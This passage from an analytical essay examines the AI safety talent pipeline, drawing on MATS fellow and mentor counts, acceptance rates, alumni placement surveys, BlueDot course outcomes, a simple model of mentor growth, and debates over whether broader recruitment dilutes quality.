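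Figures Kidd gave in that discussion allow a harsher test. About 80 percent of alumni were working on AI safety, and 27 percent of those, or 22 percent of all alumni, did so at for-profit companies. (Kidd had first described the 27 percent as working at leading AI developers, and later corrected this.) Kidd put the share of alumni doing capabilities work at the leading developers at about 2 percent. If we count everyone doing safety work at for-profit companies as doing harm, along with the capabilities researchers, about 24 percent of alumni do harm and 58 percent do good. MATS then does net good only if *r* is above roughly 0.4, so it passes easily at 5 and barely at 0.5. This count is deliberately unfair to MATS, because many of these companies don't train large models at all. Surveys of where alumni work can't settle the remaining disagreement about *r*, in particular whether safety research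 inside an AI developer makes its models safer or mostly makes the company look responsible.

A former recruiter who spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping MIRI at the AIRCS workshops described one participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still there in 2025. The recruiter couldn't think of a clearer case of having changed someone's mind. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, but said that a brief conversation can redirect someone's career while the recruiter learns very little about them. This is also a reason not to rely on Pace's four-day workshops, which he modeled on AIRCS. They might help an organization choose whom to invest in, but they can also change the plans of people it doesn't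 choose and never sees again.

Kidd answered that very few MATS alumni worked at OpenAI in any role. But he acknowledged that OpenAI had a better reputation among safety researchers in 2018 than it has now, and that some of the companies alumni join today may lose theirs in the same way. He accepted that some people would end up doing counterproductive work if the field grew fast enough to matter.

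Funders still think the risk is worth taking. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles what you would have achieved alone and takes very little time. In 2023, Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were doing useful work on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty percent listed a program or organization that the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. This is good evidence that field-builders can change what people do, although some of the respondents came through those same programs and knew who was running the survey. But the team chose people who were doing well by its own standards, so the survey would mostly have missed recruits like the one who went to OpenAI. Bergal acknowledges that the work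 can do harm, and expects it to go well when thoughtful people who know the field are in charge.

### Filtering applicants

In 2023, MATS understood the worry about judgment mainly as a concern that fellows would copy their mentors' opinions. It encouraged fellows to take charge of their own projects, let several change mentors, and mixed fellows from different streams in its housing. Its advice on mentors' views was to "download but don't defer". These are sensible measures against too much deference, but they don't help with the newcomers Pace described, who had learned what to say.

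Kidd wrote in 2025 that he didn't really understand the fear of dilution. He argued that if outreach attracts weak candidates, grantmakers and selective programs can turn them down, and forums can moderate their posts. Habryka replied that rejected people don't simply go away. He said some feel that the field owes them something, study how it selects people, and learn to look like strong candidates. In the worst case, he said, they organize to weaken the standards that kept them out. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to admit more students and inflate their grades. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants, though he allowed that it might come with time.

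Another commenter pointed out that filtering takes up skilled people's time, and that a harsher filter rejects more good candidates. Beginners also need able people around them in local groups long before they apply to anything selective, so those groups can get worse even while the fellowships they feed keep their standards high. A different commenter noted that investment banks and trading firms also attract crowds of applicants who game the criteria, and seem to manage. But AI safety groups can't check performance as quickly as a trading firm, which soon sees who is losing money.

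### Whether MATS fellows have got worse

Kidd mentioned in his reply that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought it obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He said that by the end of the program half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd called that claim incorrect and said that mentors' ratings, coding-test scores and job placements had all improved, and that a much smaller share of applicants now got in.

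Tougher competition doesn't settle the matter, since Habryka said he would also expect it if more people were learning to game the process. He suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because MATS had added mentors who mainly wanted machine learning skill, and MATS was now good at finding people with it. Kidd replied that this was basically correct and that he considered it an improvement. More of the mentors wanted people who could run experiments well, and many believed that fellows could learn strategy on the job.

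By this point Habryka and Kidd were measuring different things. A cohort can get better at running experiments and worse at explaining what they are for. Habryka asked whether MATS had individual mentors' ratings over time, which would fairly test their remaining disagreement. If a mentor who has always looked for conceptual ability rates recent fellows lower than earlier ones, the change isn't just in who does the rating. Kidd didn't provide such figures in the discussion.

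Someone who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programs partly agreed with each of them. This person met excellent people in 2025 but guessed that overall quality had slipped a little, with fewer very impressive participants than in 2023 but also fewer very incompetent ones. Most of the 2025 fellows were very concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, though some seemed never to have thought seriously about it. These are one person's impressions, but they would fit a selection process that had become better at excluding weak candidates and somewhat more likely to miss unusual ones. That change would hurt the field if a few exceptional people do most of the important work, but help if it mainly needs reliable researchers.

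Some of the change could also have happened even if nobody gamed the application and the selectors made no mistakes. Another commenter suggested that the earliest cohorts could draw on people who had been thinking about AI safety for years and were waiting for something like MATS. Once those people had taken part, fewer of them were left for later cohorts.

One MATS mentor cared less about whether fellows feared extinction than about whether they wanted to understand how intelligence works. The mentor found most of the projects at a recent poster session shallow and partly blamed incentives, since a fellow who spends three months thinking may learn a great deal but has nothing to show an employer. The mentor had begun choosing people who seemed comfortable with that. The shortage of jobs probably affects the quality of the work. When many fellows compete for few jobs, it makes sense for each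 of them to choose a low-risk project with a clear result. They would have less need to do so if more employers were willing to hire people without such a result.

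## What the evidence shows about mentors, applicants and jobs

MATS is the best place to look for a shortage of mentors, because it counts both the newcomers it accepts as fellows and the researchers who offer to mentor them. Since 2022, the number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows.

| Program | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
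| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| MATS, summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The MATS fellowship is not short of people offering to mentor. In 2022 it accepted everyone who applied to mentor, but for summer 2025 it had 115 mentor applications and used 57 mentors. For the following winter it accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants, as Kidd wrote in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*.

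But employers still report a shortage. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that a lack of senior people who can supervise others was a major limit on technical organizations. Even with money available, a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and they rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation.

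Both can be true, because mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. A mentor can offer an hour a week for one summer and then stop, while a manager has to keep finding useful work for someone for years. Volunteer mentors also differ a lot in quality. In a 2024 survey, MATS alumni said they got the least from mentors who had little time or little mentoring experience. Kidd wrote in the comments on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows.

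Mentors also provide less supervision than their number suggests. In MATS's largest shared stream, several researchers may supervise one project, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has worked with about 60 fellows on his own. Nobody has published a comparison of the mentors MATS accepts with those it rejects, so some of those rejected may be good mentors.

The interviews have weaknesses too. MATS summarized impressions and gave few counts, and it benefits when employers believe they need people who have already completed a fellowship. Some large organizations also told MATS that they could supervise more staff but that internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. More mentors wouldn't help those employers. Overall, a shortage of mentorship seems to limit jobs and places with the best mentors, but it limits fellowship places in general much less.

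### How fast the field can train its own mentors

Some fellows eventually become mentors, so the shortage might shrink by itself. A simple model gives an idea of how long this takes. Suppose that each mentor trains two people a year, that one in ten of those people starts mentoring three years later, and that no mentor ever leaves. If *M*(*t*) is the number of mentors in year *t*, then

*M*(*t* + 3) = *M*(*t* + 2) + 0.2 *M*(*t*)

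The last term is the number of new mentors, which is a tenth of the 2*M*(*t*) people trained three years earlier. If the number of mentors grows by the same factor *g* every year, then *g*³ = *g*² + 0.2, so *g* is about 1.15 and the supply of mentors grows about 15 percent a year. These inputs are invented, but the model is useful for comparing remedies.

| Change to the model | Yearly growth in mentors |
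|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| People start mentoring after one year instead of three | 20% |
| One in five becomes a mentor instead of one in ten | 25% |
| Experienced outsiders add 10% to the mentors each year | 23% |
| 5% of mentors leave each year | 11% |

Doubling the share of people who become mentors helps more than cutting the delay by two years. Getting each mentor to train four people instead of two would have the same effect as that doubling, but only if the extra people were taught just as well. Recruiting a few experienced outsiders does almost as much, which is a reason to favor programs for people who have already led research elsewhere.

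Even if every trainee became a mentor after three years, the number of mentors would grow only 70 percent a year, short of the 78 percent that Kidd's upper target requires and far short of Hobbhahn's 216 percent. A field growing that fast would have to bring in most of its supervisors from outside, have each of them supervise many more people, or let near-beginners supervise beginners. The number of MATS mentors nearly doubled every year from 2022 to 2026, but MATS could draw on working researchers who had never mentored for it, and that supply will run out at some point.

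### Who gets turned away

MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, according to Kidd. The 2025 rate was about 7 percent among people who finished the application. For summer 2026, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 completed applications for about 120 places, up from 1,454 the summer before.

Much of that last increase may come from a change in what MATS counted. If the 98 fellows of summer 2025 were 4.3 percent of everyone who began an application, about 2,300 people began one, slightly more than the 2,210 counted for 2026. The application had a new structure in 2026, and that year's count seems to include everyone who submitted the first form. Interest may therefore have been roughly flat between the two summers.

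The applicant figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses that has no named author but uses the fellowship's internal records. It contains some errors. The text describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree and a shrinking share with doctorates, but in the accompanying table the bachelor's share falls from 44 to 35 percent and the doctoral share rises from 20 to 28 percent over four cohorts. The doctoral share then drops to 8 percent in summer 2026, but that summer's figures add up to only 75 percent. With a quarter of the applicants missing, the drop isn't good evidence that people with doctorates have lost interest.

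The number of applicants who reached the later stages of selection is a better guide than the total to how many of those rejected could have done useful work. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants after removing duplicates. Mentors received 804 of the applications, invited 519 people to a test or interview, and ranked 189 they wanted to work with. Of those, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. By the mentors' rankings, there were 1.5 suitable people for each place. If everyone invited to a test or interview was suitable, there were about four per place.

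Both numbers are near the bottom of Hobbhahn's guess of 2 to 20 capable people per place. They could be too low, because a mentor with room for one fellow has little reason to rank ten applicants, and automated scoring had removed most applicants before any mentor saw them. Even so, they are evidence against counting all 2,000 rejected applicants as wasted talent.

The selection process is also fairly imprecise. In three cohorts, application information explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not their mentor ratings. MATS could check this only for the people it admitted, who had all scored fairly well, so the test may still be good at excluding very weak programmers. But people who just missed a place were probably about as good as those who just got one. Kidd cited both coding scores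 and mentor ratings in one of his arguments that fellows were improving. The analysis weakens that argument, since the scores didn't predict the ratings, and average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to the winter 2026 program.

MATS is one of many fellowships, and the others have grown too. Anthropic's fellowship has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had hardly changed in about two years, because the number of places had grown along with interest. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026.

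Jobs have grown much more slowly. At the 25 percent a year that Kidd estimates, the field adds about 150 technical researchers annually and grows 1.6-fold in two years, whereas Hobbhahn wanted tenfold growth. Even if the true number is twice as high, fellowships are producing several graduates for every new job. That ratio overstates the competition for jobs, because some graduates still have years of study left and others are counted more than once after attending two or three programs. Even so, adding fellowship places now mostly delays rejection until after people have spent months on training.

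### What happens after training

MATS now reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work on AI safety. Its earlier figure, for pre-2025 alumni, was 80 percent. The new figure includes people who finished in 2025 and have had less time to find a job, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that jobs have become scarcer. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, also gives a figure of about 80 percent.

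However, some people work on AI safety without having a job in it. In the 2024 alumni survey, 49 percent of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently; in Hobbhahn's terms, the field had trained them but not absorbed them. Some of these independent researchers had good grants, but one respondent had applied for safety positions for years and found living on short grants too stressful.

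MATS's follow-up of fellows who stayed on for the spring 2024 extension is more discouraging. Within five months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6 percent were at technical safety organizations. A third were doing independent research and 22 percent were pursuing a PhD. By December 2024, 17 percent had not found work. MATS had chosen these fellows for further funding after seeing their research, so one might expect them to do better than other fellows. Their mentors' expectations had also been modest. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged that 41 percent of the fellows they evaluated could get an offer from an AI safety team within a year.

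None of these figures measures how many people would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 training programs and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who hadn't taken part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. In the MATS survey, 30 percent of alumni said they would have come without any stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people that motivated would often have entered the field by another route.

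Thomas-Walters adds that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person wouldn't have entered it otherwise and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. The second condition is the harder one to meet when a post attracts many trained applicants. A program can still help by giving an employer a better candidate or saving it weeks of searching, but that is worth less than adding a researcher.

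A better test would be fairly easy to run because programs already score their applicants. They could compare what applicants just above and just below the cutoff were doing 18 months later. If selection is as imprecise as MATS's records suggest, the two groups should have started out nearly alike. A single program has too few applicants near its cutoff for a reliable answer, so Thomas-Walters wants several programs to pool their data.

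Kidd objected to a different proposal, a commenter's suggestion that MATS choose among its best applicants by lottery. He said mentors are volunteers who wouldn't accept fellows they hadn't picked, and that there was too little time before powerful AI to risk a weaker cohort. He also said MATS mainly tries to get people into the field sooner. But comparing past applicants requires no lottery and would also measure the time saved. A more serious problem is that this comparison covers only borderline applicants. If three exceptional fellows produce most of a cohort's value, it could miss nearly all of that value. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional fellows are also the most likely to succeed without the program.

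BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, advertises that 25 percent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define the term. A quarter of its 10,000-plus alumni would be at least 2,500 people, more than twice the estimated number working full-time in AI safety in 2025. Either the term includes many jobs outside AI safety, or the rate doesn't apply to most of the alumni.

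BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* counted 123 of 342 participants, or 36 percent, who went on to work in AI safety, though people often repeat the figure as 37 percent. Staff searched for each person online and sent a survey in January 2024. Of the 123, 18 were already working in the field when they were admitted, 85 already wanted to, and 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believed that most of those 20 would not have entered the field without the course.

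Those 20 are 6 percent of the people admitted. At about £440 a student, the course cost roughly £7,500 for each of them, which would be very cheap if BlueDot is right about why they changed direction. But the release of ChatGPT late that year may have changed some minds too. BlueDot also didn't reliably know who had attended that year, so some of its alumni may have skipped most of the course. Looking up what the roughly 100 rejected applicants did next would have been a useful check.

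### Whom employers want

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes three types of worker, based on 31 interviews by MATS. *Iterators* are good at running experiments quickly and learning from the results. *Connectors* link theory to experiments and come up with new research agendas. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

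The safety teams at big AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had long lists of experiments to run. Organizations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, since a founder with an agenda usually doesn't need a second person with a different one. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff prioritized Amplifiers. Few employers were looking for Connectors, although many applicants to MATS hoped to be one. The low demand for Connectors is a problem for Kidd's and Hobbhahn's plans, because a person with a new agenda may have to found an organization just to work on it.

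MATS started that study to check the common claim that the field mainly lacks research leaders, and found the claim only partly true. The shortage was mostly at medium-sized organizations, and even there the ability to manage people often mattered more than original ideas. Good managers who aren't leading researchers could therefore provide some of the supervision that juniors need.

In the late 2025 interviews, employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers could spot bad program design by an AI agent and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accepted the result and someone later had to rewrite it. AI agents have improved greatly since those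 interviews, so these changes may come sooner than employers expected. MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings had held up, which is a reason not to plan a career around the newer ones.

Automation could also worsen the shortage of supervisors. People usually learn to supervise research by doing a lot of it, much of it routine. If employers stop hiring juniors and the share of trainees who become mentors falls from one in ten to one in twenty, growth in the model above drops from 15 percent a year to under 9. But mentors may be able to supervise more fellows if AI systems help those fellows with code and literature. Which effect is larger depends on whether AI can also teach people to choose good questions.

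Clay argues that the field trains too many researchers and too few of everyone else. He counted over 20 full-time fellowships in 2025, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Someone who is good at management or politics therefore has to compete as a researcher first, and many give up. Two organizations that launched a program for such people in 2026 reported that research vacancies often draw dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may draw hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the basic requirements. The two organizations had a reason to stress this shortage, since they were promoting their program, but MATS also added a track for founders and field-builders that autumn.

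One experienced manager disagreed with part of Clay's argument. This manager would choose a researcher who had learned to manage over a business graduate who had discovered AI safety later, because researchers can learn to manage people but business graduates usually can't learn enough technical judgment. That makes sense for someone who sets research priorities. It is less convincing for finance, recruitment or events, and yams and colleagues found that organizations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little background in AI safety. For policy work, employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works and could learn it only by working there.

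Leaders of the field seem to share some of Clay's priorities. In February 2026, 58 people attending a private summit on existential risk each chose up to three areas they thought most needed more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. But the organizers had invited people partly for their views, and published answers only from those who agreed to have them published. One critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Attendees also reportedly agreed that the field lacks talent more than money, but this is even weaker evidence because it came from memos they wrote, not from a survey question.

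Whether to recruit from the wider public depends on what the recruits would do. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that most smart people work outside AI safety, so broader outreach should bring in new ideas and do good overall even if average quality falls. Habryka thinks the extra applicants would make it harder to recognize the good ones. For junior research posts, the numbers now support Habryka's caution, because another thousand applicants would compete for places that already have several suitable candidates. But the number of applicants for those posts is a poor reason not to search widely for experienced managers or former officials, whom employers struggle to find. Political campaigns can also recruit widely, because they can use thousands of volunteers without giving each of them a research supervisor.
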